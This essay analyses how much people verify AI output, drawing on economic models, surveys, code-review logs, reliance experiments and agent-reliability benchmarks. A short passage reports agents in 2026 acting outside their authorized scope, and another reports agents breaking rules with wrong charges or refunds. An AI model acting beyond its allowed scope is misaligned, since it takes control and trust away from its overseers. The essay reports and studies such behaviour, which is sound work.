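People can usually skim a piece of work instead of checking all of it or none of it. In Lijo's model, a worker searches a draft for an error, and each extra minute is less likely than the last to reveal one. She stops when the chance of finding an error no longer justifies another minute.

Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to fix, but wastes ten hours if it gets out. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the worker should spend about 12 minutes checking each draft. At 1 per cent, she should spend less than a minute, and below about 0.85 per cent she should stop checking. But as long as she checks at all, 0.85 per cent of drafts still go out with errors, so improvements in the system save her time without reducing the mistakes that get out. This rate is constant because of the particular search formula used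 here. Under other assumptions, it is only roughly constant or not constant at all.

If the model is roughly right, the quality of finished work is a poor measure of how good the AI is. The time people spend checking would be a better measure, since it falls steadily as the system improves, long before anyone stops checking altogether. It would still have the problems in the table above, because tired or busy workers also spend less time checking.

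Overconfidence wastes more time than excessive caution. In this example, a worker who thinks the system is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes per draft, but the net loss is about 33 minutes once someone has dealt with the extra errors. This applies when the true error rate is high enough that she still does some checking. A worker who thinks the system is ten times less reliable than it is wastes only about seven minutes. A manager who measured only how long the drafts took would prefer the overconfident worker.

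### When output outgrows the capacity to verify it

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They give every task a cost to automate, which falls as computing power grows, and a cost to verify:

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay / experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether the work was right. It is milliseconds for an error that stops a program from running and years for a bad investment. Experienced people can often see a problem without waiting for the result, but they charge more, so hiring an expert doesn't always make verification cheaper.

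Tasks fall into four groups, depending on whether AI can do them more cheaply than people and whether anyone can afford to verify the result:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheaper to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Cheaper for people to do** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Suppose that out of 100 tasks, AI can do 70 more cheaply than people can, and people can afford to verify 50, with 40 tasks in both groups. The "measurability gap" is 70 minus 50, or 20 tasks. But the runaway risk zone contains 30 tasks, which is the 70 minus the 40 that people can afford to verify. The gap is smaller because it also subtracts the 10 tasks that people can afford to verify but AI can't yet do more cheaply.

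Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen because companies can add computers much faster than they can add experienced people. Automation may even reduce the number of experienced people, because junior staff learn to spot mistakes by doing the routine work that AI would take over. In the model, halving the routine work that people do, without giving them any other practice, eventually halves their experience and doubles the cost of verification (if wages stay the same). Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". They suggest simulated practice as a partial replacement, much as pilots train in simulators.

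Murray's *Seeing real value from AI* reports that the researchers call using AI to check AI a "tempting shortcut", because two systems that share the same assumptions can miss the same errors. A second model might catch 80 per cent of the mistakes that people plant in a contract but only 10 per cent of those that a similar model makes. If it costs a dollar to run, it is still well worth using, since at a 3 per cent error rate it saves $150 per contract. The danger is that the firm assumes it will catch 80 per cent of the first model's mistakes and stops having lawyers check the contracts.

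Competition makes this worse. A firm that uses unverified output gets the savings, while its customers or the public may bear much of the loss. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect that it will become in firms' own interest to deploy systems nobody has verified, which they consider a market failure. They see the argument over whether AI has reached AGI as a distraction, since in their model the value of AI work is limited by how much of it people can verify.

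Their model probably overstates the harm from ordinary errors. It calculates harm by multiplying the amount of AI work, the share that nobody reliably verifies, and how far the systems have drifted from what people want, so unverified work does no harm in the model unless the systems drift. In the model, drift also gets worse as the measurability gap widens. This is plausible if a company keeps training a system to hit targets without looking at how it hits them. But a system that gets one contract in 1,000 wrong won't start making more mistakes just because lawyers stop reading its drafts, unless the contracts or the system change.

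### Appropriate reliance

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have been asking how much people should rely on automation since long before language models. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse, or relying on a machine too much, from disuse, or relying on it too little. In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See argued that designers should aim for appropriate trust, which matches what the machine can do, rather than greater trust.

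Reliance is a behavior, and trust is an attitude that can lead to it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, point out that people may also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A nurse at the end of a double shift might accept a machine's answer without trusting it much.

In a typical experiment, a person answers a question, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. An older scoring method ignores the person's first answer, so someone who was already right and happens to agree with the AI counts as relying on it appropriately. A newer method, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) found in ten recent studies, tracks whether people change their answers. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes its two measures: how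 often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right, and how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

Suppose a clerk is wrong and the AI is right on 20 questions, and she switches to the AI's answer on 15 of them. On another 10 questions, she is right and the AI is wrong, and she keeps her answer on 4. She scores 75 per cent for relying on the AI and 40 per cent for relying on herself, which suggests that she defers too easily.

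These measures score each decision by its outcome, so a sensible policy can score badly. Someone who sends 100 AI-drafted emails without reading them, at a 3 per cent error rate, will send about three bad ones. Each would count as overreliance, although reading all 100 would have taken more effort than it was worth.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) avoids this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and the same stakes. It defines reliance as the probability of following the AI's recommendation. People can fall short of the ideal by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by following it about the right amount but failing to tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. For example, suppose 10 of the 100 clauses a model drafts are bad. A lawyer who rejects those 10 and a lawyer who rejects 10 at random rely on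 the model equally often, but only the first can tell the good clauses from the bad ones.

All of this is harder to apply to language models. Ibrahim and colleagues note that most studies used systems that gave simple labels or true-or-false judgements, while a language model's answer may be partly right or concern a question with no agreed answer. Someone who asks for a 20-page report also usually has no initial answer of their own to compare it with.

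### Warranted reliance

A definition of AGI needs a stronger condition than appropriate reliance. The out-of-practice lawyer is reasonable to stop checking, since her checks are no longer worth the effort, but her decision is not evidence that the system is good. Someone else might leave a system unchecked out of laziness and get lucky.

Reliance is warranted when people know that the error rate is low enough for what is at stake. We can define "low enough" by the same threshold as before, but with the factors unrelated to the system fixed. The checker should be competent and have a normal workload, and *L* should include everybody's losses, not just the firm's. For the contracts, the threshold is again 0.5 per cent. In the table of reasons to stop checking, only the improved system meets this standard, and only once someone has shown that its error rate is 0.3 per cent.

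This standard requires some people to stay good at checking, or at least a way of noticing when they don't. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes regular "AI-off" tests, in which people work without AI so that their employer can see whether their skills are declining. The paper tests the idea only in a simulation. An employer could measure *d* more directly by planting known errors in some of the AI's work and counting how many the checkers find.

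### What it costs to know

Suppose a firm checks *n* contracts and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 0.5 per cent, the probability of finding none would be 0.995ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent when *n* reaches 598. The firm therefore needs about 600 error-free checks to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 0.5 per cent. At $200 each, the checks cost $120,000. As a rule of thumb for the number of checks needed, Lijo divides 3 by the error rate to be ruled out.

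A single error raises the number to about 950. Even a system that is wrong only once in 1,000 contracts, five times better than the firm requires, has a 45 per cent chance of failing the test by making at least one error in the first 600.

These figures assume that checkers catch every error. If they catch 80 per cent of errors, the firm needs about 750 clean checks, and if they catch 10 per cent, it needs about 6,000. A firm with bad checkers will find few errors and may overestimate how good its system is.

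The evidence also costs more when the stakes are higher. To show that *p* × *d* × *L* is less than *c*, a firm has to show that its checks find errors at a rate below *c* / *L*. By the rule of thumb, this takes about 3*L* / *c* clean checks, which cost 3*L* in total. Finding out whether to stop checking therefore costs about $60 for the emails and about $150,000 for the contracts. For work where an error would cost $50 million, the evidence would cost $150 million, so few organizations could justify leaving such work unchecked on this kind of evidence alone.

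AGI also requires breadth. Evidence that a system does good work on contracts doesn't show that it can prepare tax returns. Testing 50 occupations to the same standard would take at least 30,000 error-free checks, and probably more, because most occupations involve more than one kind of task. A new version of the model may make different mistakes, and then the checks would have to start again.

Lijo writes that "Autonomy is earned by checking," and once people stop checking, they stop collecting this evidence. Some errors come to light anyway, but others may take years. A firm could keep checking a random sample, but if it handles 1,000 contracts a year and checks one in 20, it will take 12 years to collect 600 checks, and it will presumably have replaced the model many times by then.

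The best reply is that firms can share the work. If 600 firms each checked one contract of a similar kind and published the result, each would spend $200. But they would all have to use the same version of the system for similar tasks and report their failures honestly.

### Measuring how much people can delegate

In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) proposes measuring how much human help a system needs to do good work. Testers choose a maximum number of human interventions per task, such as 10, and then reduce it. The "autonomy demand" is the share of interventions removed, so a demand of 0 allows all 10, 0.7 allows three, and 1 allows none. The "delegability frontier" plots the best average quality the system can reach at each level of demand. If a system needs at least three interventions to reach the target quality, its "fraction delegable" is 70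 per cent.

This would be harder to distort than a record of what users do, since busy or careless users wouldn't affect the result. It also measures potential rather than deployment, as Morris and colleagues recommend. But the 70 per cent refers to levels of autonomy, not to the share of tasks people can delegate. Average quality can also hide rare disasters, just as an average over ten abilities can hide a missing one. And someone who reads everything without changing it may count as making no interventions, unless the testers include her reading time. Chojecki illustrates the scale with invented numbers and doesn't test any real system.

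*The Checking Problem* suggests a simpler measure: the share of output that people still have to inspect to keep the remaining errors below a limit, such as 1 per cent. A system does better on this measure if its confidence scores help people find its errors. Suppose 30 of 1,000 outputs contain errors. If the confidence scores are unrelated to the errors, you have to inspect about 667 outputs to leave only 10 errors, even if you catch every error you see. If 20 of the errors are among the 200 outputs with the lowest confidence scores, you only have to inspect those 200. The second system needs less than a third as much checking as the first, although both are equally accurate.

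The firm has to choose the confidence cut-off before it knows where the errors are. *The Checking Problem* therefore sets the cut-off on half the cases and tests it on the other half. Choosing it with hindsight would make the system look better than it could be in practice.

### Insurance as a test

An insurer that covers AI errors has money at stake and can pool evidence from many firms. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to profit from taking responsibility for AI's work, a business Catalini calls "liability as a service," according to Murray. They argue that insurers will first need standard incident reports and records of what the systems did.

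The price of cover matters more than whether an insurer offers it. At a 3 per cent error rate, covering a $50,000 loss costs the insurer an average of $1,500 per contract, so it could profitably sell that policy for $2,000. An insurer that charged only $50 for full cover would have to expect errors in fewer than one contract in 1,000. The conditions matter too, because a cheap policy that requires a lawyer to read every contract is no evidence that the firm can stop checking.

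Insurance can also change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. If the policy pays all but the first $1,000 of a loss, the firm's threshold rises to 25 per cent, as in the earlier table, and the firm may stop checking because it is insured. Insurers try to prevent this with exclusions and inspections, but those are also a form of checking.

A fair test might be whether insurers charge no more to cover unchecked AI work than the same work by a competent professional. This fits the version of the reliance-based definition based on whether people check AI more than they would check such a person. A very accurate system could still fail this test. Lawyers mostly make their mistakes separately, but if thousands of firms use the same model, one flaw could lead to thousands of claims in the same week, and an insurer might refuse to cover that risk at any price.

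## Whether people check AI output, and why they stop

Surveys and software logs provide some of the figures on checking that Pete Flint's essay lacks. The surveys cover many kinds of work, but they depend on people remembering and admitting what they do. Logs show what people did, but most of the published ones come from software development, where the tools record who reviewed what.

### What people say they do

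*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. According to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, 66 per cent relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56 per cent made mistakes in their work because of AI.

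*Trust in AI global insights 2025 Australia snapshot* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025) reports that 57 per cent of Australians had "relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy". How far this first figure supports Flint depends on how people understood the question, since someone who did this once last year could say yes, as could someone who does it all day. The survey therefore shows that many people sometimes skip the check, which is much less than Flint claims.

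Only 46 per cent of people in the global study were willing to trust AI systems. The two percentages may describe different groups, since not everyone uses AI at work, but together they suggest that some people who are unwilling to trust AI still use its answers without checking them.

Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap* comes closer to measuring a habit. In this survey of over 1,000 employed Americans, 35 per cent said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder, reports that AI plays some role in the typical week of 52 per cent of workers, but that only 40 per cent have used AI tools for work, so it isn't clear whom the 35 per cent is a share of.

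An essay in Social Europe reports the more reassuring finding that 77 per cent of more than 2,000 American workers review AI-assisted work more carefully than work done by hand. The figure comes from Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Report* (2026), a survey of 2,078 workers in April 2026, where it covers only how people review a *co-worker's* output when they know AI was involved. Founder Reports' *AI Is Quietly Adding to Your Manager's Workload*, which draws on the same survey, reports that many people admit to not thoroughly verifying what AI tools tell them. Someone who scrutinizes a colleague's AI-written report could easily send out their own without reading it.

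In the Founder Reports survey, 45 per cent of workers had fixed or redone a co-worker's work that relied too heavily on AI. The figure was 63 per cent among top executives and vice presidents, compared with 38 per cent among people who manage nobody. So the people who receive the work do some of the checking that its authors skip. Anyone applying a reliance-based definition would have to follow each piece of work to the last person who might read it.

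Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) has the best sample of these surveys, because the polling company Ipsos recruited people from a random selection of addresses instead of letting them volunteer. In July 2026, 1,106 employed Americans described how they used AI for ten common work tasks. They used 66 per cent of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, but only 6 per cent unchanged. People who made minor edits presumably looked at the output, but they may not have checked it, since someone can improve the tone of a paragraph and leave a false number in it.

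The same survey counts against Flint's claim that AI is now the default for most people on most tasks, at least at work. Among people who do each task, the share who use AI for it ranged from 25 per cent for maintaining records to 57 per cent for designing software. AI rarely did most of the task, but one worker in five said AI now handles something they used to hand to a colleague or contractor.

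In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89 per cent of the software developers surveyed said they check whether AI's comments on a colleague's code are valid. But 79 per cent also use AI to understand the code they are reviewing or to guide the review, so the human check partly depends on AI.

### What the logs show

A developer who wants to change a program usually submits a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague can read before merging it into the main code. The software that manages pull requests stores every approval and comment.

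*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a medium-sized software company, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times.

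The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment, which He and colleagues treat as substantive review, fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Meanwhile, the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Combining the human figures with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests at the start:

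| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| **Total** | **100** | **310** |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, even though the rate of substantive review nearly halved. The number of pull requests that nobody reviewed rose ninefold.

A shortage of reviewers seems to explain the skipped reviews better than growing trust in AI does. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, people were just as likely to review those labelled as AI-written as the others, and wrote about 9 per cent more comments on them. If reviewers had been skipping code because they trusted AI, they would presumably have skipped AI-written code first. Late in the period, the company also began to approve some changes automatically, so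 skipping review was partly management's decision. This is close to what Bartolucci and Vivo's model of a review queue predicts.

The quality of the code didn't visibly suffer. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of their merged changes, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. He and his colleagues regard this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss many defects and are a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain. The company may have been checking too much before, or it may be building up problems that nobody has found, and reversal rates can't be used to tell which until those problems surface.

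This was one unusually enthusiastic company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) looked at public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. For changes with no detectable AI use, the share that another person reviewed stayed at about 80 per cent between early 2024 and mid-2026. The share for AI-assisted changes was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. For accounts that submit hundreds of changes a quarter with automated tools, the share fell from about 50 per cent to under 30.

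Comments per line fell much more sharply. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36 per cent as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes, and 46 per cent as many on other changes, as they had on all changes in early 2024. But the typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code, which suggests that reviewers were writing about as many comments as before, or slightly more, spread over far more code. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with an average. Fewer comments per line also don't necessarily mean less reading, since a careful reviewer may have nothing to say about good code.

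Other studies of public code find both neglect and extra scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people made with AI closed without any explicit review. Developers with little responsibility for the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, the opposite of what you would expect if reviewers concentrated on the riskiest work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. Both findings can be true if reviewers ignore many AI-written changes and discuss the others at length.

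### How supervision changes with experience

A user can check each action an AI agent takes as well as the final result. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before each action unless the user turns on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that the figure was over 40 per cent by 750 sessions.

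However, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, or stretches of work, compared with 5 per cent for people who had used it about ten times. Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. A beginner who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong.

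This is plausible, and it means the approval figures alone overstate how much supervision people have given up. But people still let about nine turns in ten finish, and the logs don't record whether they were watching. The experienced users are also a select group. The data cover only accounts opened in the previous five months, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. People who found the agent untrustworthy had presumably stopped using it long before.

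Anthropic also found that the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They lengthened steadily instead of jumping whenever a new model came out, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. Some users probably gave the same model more freedom as they got used to it, or tried more ambitious projects.

In data from other companies' products built on Claude, people had some involvement in 87 per cent of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67 per cent on the most complex ones. Anthropic's explanation is that approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Here too, people check less because checking takes more effort, not because the work is safer. The stakes were usually low, though. Claude, which classified the actions, judged only 0.8 per cent of them irreversible.

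### What people do when the AI is wrong

Logs rarely record whether the AI was right, so researchers can't use them to tell whether people rely on it more when it is right. Experimenters can test this because they can decide in advance which answers will be wrong.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments at the Wharton business school, in which 1,372 people answered questions that tempt people into a quick mistake. For example, if a notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen, most people want to say that the pen costs 20 cents, but it costs 10. Participants could consult a chatbot on each question. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to answer some questions correctly and to confidently give the tempting wrong answer to others.

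In the first experiment, people without a chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. People with one got 71.0 per cent right when it was correct and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the questions and usually accepted its answer when they did. The percentages below show how often people who consulted the chatbot followed it in each experiment.

| Conditions | Chatbot was right | Chatbot was wrong |
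|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 93% | 80% |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 80% | 75% |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds a question | 67% | 72% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 88% | 80% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 92% | 58% |

Under time pressure, people followed wrong AI answers slightly more often than right ones, though that difference could be chance. They did best when they earned a small bonus for each correct answer and learned after each question whether they were right. Even then, they accepted more than half of the wrong AI answers they saw.

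Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt the AI's judgement as their own instead of using the AI as a tool. The 80 per cent figure probably overstates how much people surrendered, because the chatbot gave the wrong answer that most people find tempting anyway, and the figure includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm.

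The chatbot did more good than harm overall. If it was right half the time, people with access to it got about 51 per cent of the questions right on average, compared with 46 per cent for people without it. Assuming they behaved the same way whatever its accuracy, they would have matched people without it even if it was right only about 36 per cent of the time. *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026) quotes the researchers' caveat that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since a system better than its user could improve the user's results.

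The confidence results are more worrying than the accuracy results. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 per cent on average, compared with 65 per cent for those without it. Chatbot users who happened to get more wrong answers from it weren't significantly less confident. Wharton Executive Education (2026) suggests that using AI suppresses the feeling that something is wrong, which would normally make a person think again. If so, users can't rely on that feeling to know when to check.

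A second experiment used a chatbot that was usually wrong, so following it could not be called sensible delegation. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that people without AI got 27 per cent of the questions right and admitted they didn't know in 44 per cent of cases. With the chatbot, those figures fell to 9 per cent and 3 per cent. Paying people for correct answers raised accuracy to 16 per cent, still much worse than without AI.

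The pay-and-feedback group in the Wharton experiment improved more, and the feedback may be the reason, since a person who sees the chatbot fail can become suspicious of it. Many jobs don't provide such feedback because mistakes take so long to discover.

### Trust without competence, and distrust despite it

People trusted computers too much long before computers could converse well. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA mostly looked for key words in what people typed and turned their sentences into questions, so someone who said she was unhappy might be asked how long she had been unhappy. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months and knew how simple it was, began talking to it and soon asked him to leave the room. Confiding in a program isn't the same as relying on its answers, but both show that people respond to how a program's replies are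 worded, which may have little to do with whether they are correct.

Language models talk much better than ELIZA did. Ibrahim and colleagues list features that make people overestimate them, including an assured tone, citations, and a habit of agreeing with the user. In people, these are useful signs of competence because most people struggle to sound like an expert on a subject they know nothing about, but a model can produce them whether or not it is right. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) says that people easily catch obvious errors but miss false answers with plausible citations.

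People can also rely on a machine too little. Berkeley Dietvorst and two colleagues published the best-known experiments on "algorithm aversion" in 2015. People who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when it still outperformed humans. In other experiments, though, people gave an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, attribute much of the difference to the kind of task. People rely less on algorithms for tasks they consider subjective, and some resist medical AI because they fear it will overlook what is unusual about them.

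*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites research suggesting that people's confidence in their own ability may affect their reliance on AI more than their confidence in the AI does. If so, an anxious beginner and a self-assured expert could treat the same model very differently even if they agreed about how good it was.

Algorithm aversion means that a good system could fail a reliance-based definition just because its users remember an early mistake.

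### Losing the skill to check

People who rely on AI for long enough may become worse at noticing its mistakes. Shaw and Nave cite research by Budzyń and colleagues on doctors who used AI during endoscopy, an examination of the inside of the body with a camera. After repeatedly deferring to the AI, doctors could become worse at diagnosis without it.

Bodkin and colleagues describe a more direct test, a set of randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned to use an unfamiliar code library with or without AI. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, the skills they would need to review an AI's work. They also weren't significantly faster on average.

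How people use the AI seems to matter. The essay in Social Europe describes an experiment in which Turkish secondary-school students practised maths with an AI tutor. Those whose tutor gave them answers did much better during practice, but then did worse in an exam without it than students who had never had a tutor. Students whose tutor gave only hints did no worse than those who had never had one. A firm could perhaps protect its staff's skills in the same way, by having them attempt some work before they see the AI's version.

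People who still have the skill to check AI output can stop paying close attention to it. The Social Europe essay describes a hypothetical editor who reads AI-written summaries all day and finds no mistakes for a month. She still reads them, but "the eye slides", and she misses the one error in a thousand. Suppose a system's error rate falls from 3 to 0.3 per cent, while the editor's chance of catching an error falls from 80 to 10 per cent. The system makes a tenth as many errors, but the share of summaries published with a mistake falls only by about half, from 0.6 to 0.27 per cent. Her employer's records would not reveal that she was catching fewer errors, because they would list every summary as reviewed.

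Making people answer for their mistakes reduces overreliance but doesn't eliminate it. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. But Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations that a language model had invented, even though they were professionally responsible for every word and could have looked the cases up. This is a problem for the version of the reliance-based definition that counts only experienced, accountable workers, because even though they are better judges than most people, they still sometimes rely on AI when they shouldn't.

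### What people would hand over

Flint's definition also requires people to rely on AI across many parts of life. Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 American adults, all with some experience of AI, how they would feel about an agent doing various tasks for them. Each person judged nine of 45 scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life. People were more willing to delegate communication and travel than mental health, physical health or professional work. In their own words, many said that the AI could do much of a task as long as a person stayed involved or had the final say.

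The situations were imaginary, so people may behave differently when a real agent could save them an hour. Still, people who thought automation would make an activity less fulfilling wanted less automation, and that reason is unrelated to how well the agent would do the activity. For example, someone who loves cooking might refuse to delegate dinner even to an excellent chef.

Wheeler and colleagues cite a study by Shao and colleagues of 844 tasks in 104 occupations, in which workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half the tasks, they wanted more human control than experts considered technically necessary. If workers got their way, people could go on supervising AI long after they needed to. But their employers may not give them the choice, as happened to developers at He and colleagues' company when some changes began to bypass human review.

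### Closer monitoring of the most capable models

Checking hasn't declined everywhere. In 2026, after agents acted outside their authorized scope, leading developers increased monitoring of their most capable models. Bodkin and colleagues note that the incidents involved models not yet available to the public, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access.

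By Flint's definition, this moved the most capable systems further from AGI, because their mistakes could now cause more damage even though the systems were no less capable. If this continues, the first system that could do almost any mental work might also be the most closely watched, and it would meet most other definitions of AGI before it met one based on reliance.

But staff at the same companies are reading less of what the models write. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, said he barely looks at raw code any more, and that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of work that models drive. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said people there have "really no choice" but to have a second copy of the model read the first one's output, though they were still reading the code themselves a generation or so earlier. An Anthropic employee described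 days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". They say they can't keep up with the code, not that it no longer needs reading. These are only a few people's remarks, but the speakers know the systems unusually well.

Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick pieces of a company's research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI's help. If nobody could, the company would have to pause any release that depended on that work. If people failed to understand one contribution in ten, 22 audits would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. Nobody has tried the scheme at a leading AI company. It would measure whether people understand the work, which approval records don't show because people can approve work they don't understand.

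### Inferring quality from reliance

We can use the Wharton experiments to estimate how strongly a person's acceptance of an answer indicates that it is right. Suppose a chatbot is right half the time and you see someone accept its answer. In the first experiment, people accepted 93 per cent of right answers and 80 per cent of wrong ones, so their acceptance should raise your estimate of the chance that the answer is right from 50 per cent to about 54. At the acceptance rates seen with pay and immediate feedback, your estimate should rise to about 62 per cent.

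Watching more people wouldn't necessarily help. A hundred acceptances would be very strong evidence if people's mistakes were independent, but a convincing error tends to fool many people for the same reason. These questions were also unusually misleading, so acceptance might be stronger evidence in everyday work. It should be strongest where users know the subject, have time to check, and quickly find out when they were wrong. If people like that checked less often, it would be reasonable evidence that a system had improved, provided they hadn't simply been given more to read.

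A falling review rate is better evidence of how far an AI's mistakes could spread than of whether people were right to stop checking. At He and colleagues' company, nearly a third of code changes now reach the product without human review, so an undetected flaw in the AI could spread much further than before, whatever made the reviewers stop. To find out whether they were right to stop, the company would have to ask engineers to carefully read a random sample of the unreviewed changes.

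## Whether test scores predict dependable work

Reading a random sample of unreviewed code is also a test, made from the company's own work. People who would rather judge AI by its use doubt that published benchmarks can replace such a test, mainly because they think a user can't tell from a high score whether she can rely on a system.

This is a question about construct validity, or how well a test measures the ability it is named after. A valid spelling test, for example, is still a poor measure of whether someone can write. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that a high score on a test with low construct validity "may be irrelevant or even misleading". Someone who wants to stop checking an AI system's work needs a valid test of dependability. Most benchmarks for AI agents instead report the share of tasks a system completed,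 often from a single attempt at each.

### Average success and consistency

Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 90 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent. Its chance of completing ten steps without a mistake is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. To do that 90 per cent of the time, it would have to get each step right about 99 per cent of the time. For 100 steps, it would need about 99.9 per cent.

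If an agent notices and corrects half of its mistakes before moving on, its success rate per step rises to 95 per cent, and its chance of completing ten steps rises to 60 per cent.

Mistakes also tend to cluster on particular tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an agent built on GPT-5, tested on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

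A benchmark that reported only average success would rate two systems the same if each succeeded on 90 per cent of attempts, even if users could depend on one more than the other. Suppose the first fails at random, while the second always succeeds at nine kinds of task and always fails at a tenth. If a user picks one of the ten kinds at random and repeats it ten times, the first system has a 35 per cent chance of getting every attempt right and the second has a 90 per cent chance. The user can also learn which kind of task not to give the second system.

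Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured the reliability of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from another benchmark, τ-bench. Overall reliability improved only slightly over the period, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

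| Aspect of reliability | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run each task five times | Still modest, and smaller models often did as well as larger ones or better |
| Robustness | Make tools fail, change data formats, reword the request | Most models coped with failures and new formats, but many still stumbled over rewording |
| Predictability | Ask the model how confident it is | Newer models' confidence matched their average success better, but on GAIA they were no better at telling their successes from their failures |
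| Safety | Look for broken rules | Newer models broke fewer, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation |

Rabanser and colleagues calculate a model's consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A model that always fails a task scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. So a model can become much more useful while its consistency score falls. The researchers suggest that larger models are less consistent because they can solve a task in more ways, but part of the reason may be that smaller models fail more consistently.

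The results for predictability are more worrying for anyone deciding which answers to check. A model's average confidence can match its accuracy even when it is equally confident in its right and wrong answers, in which case its confidence doesn't help users find the wrong ones.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a disaster the rest of the time could still have a high average. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic.

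### Twelve hours or seventy minutes

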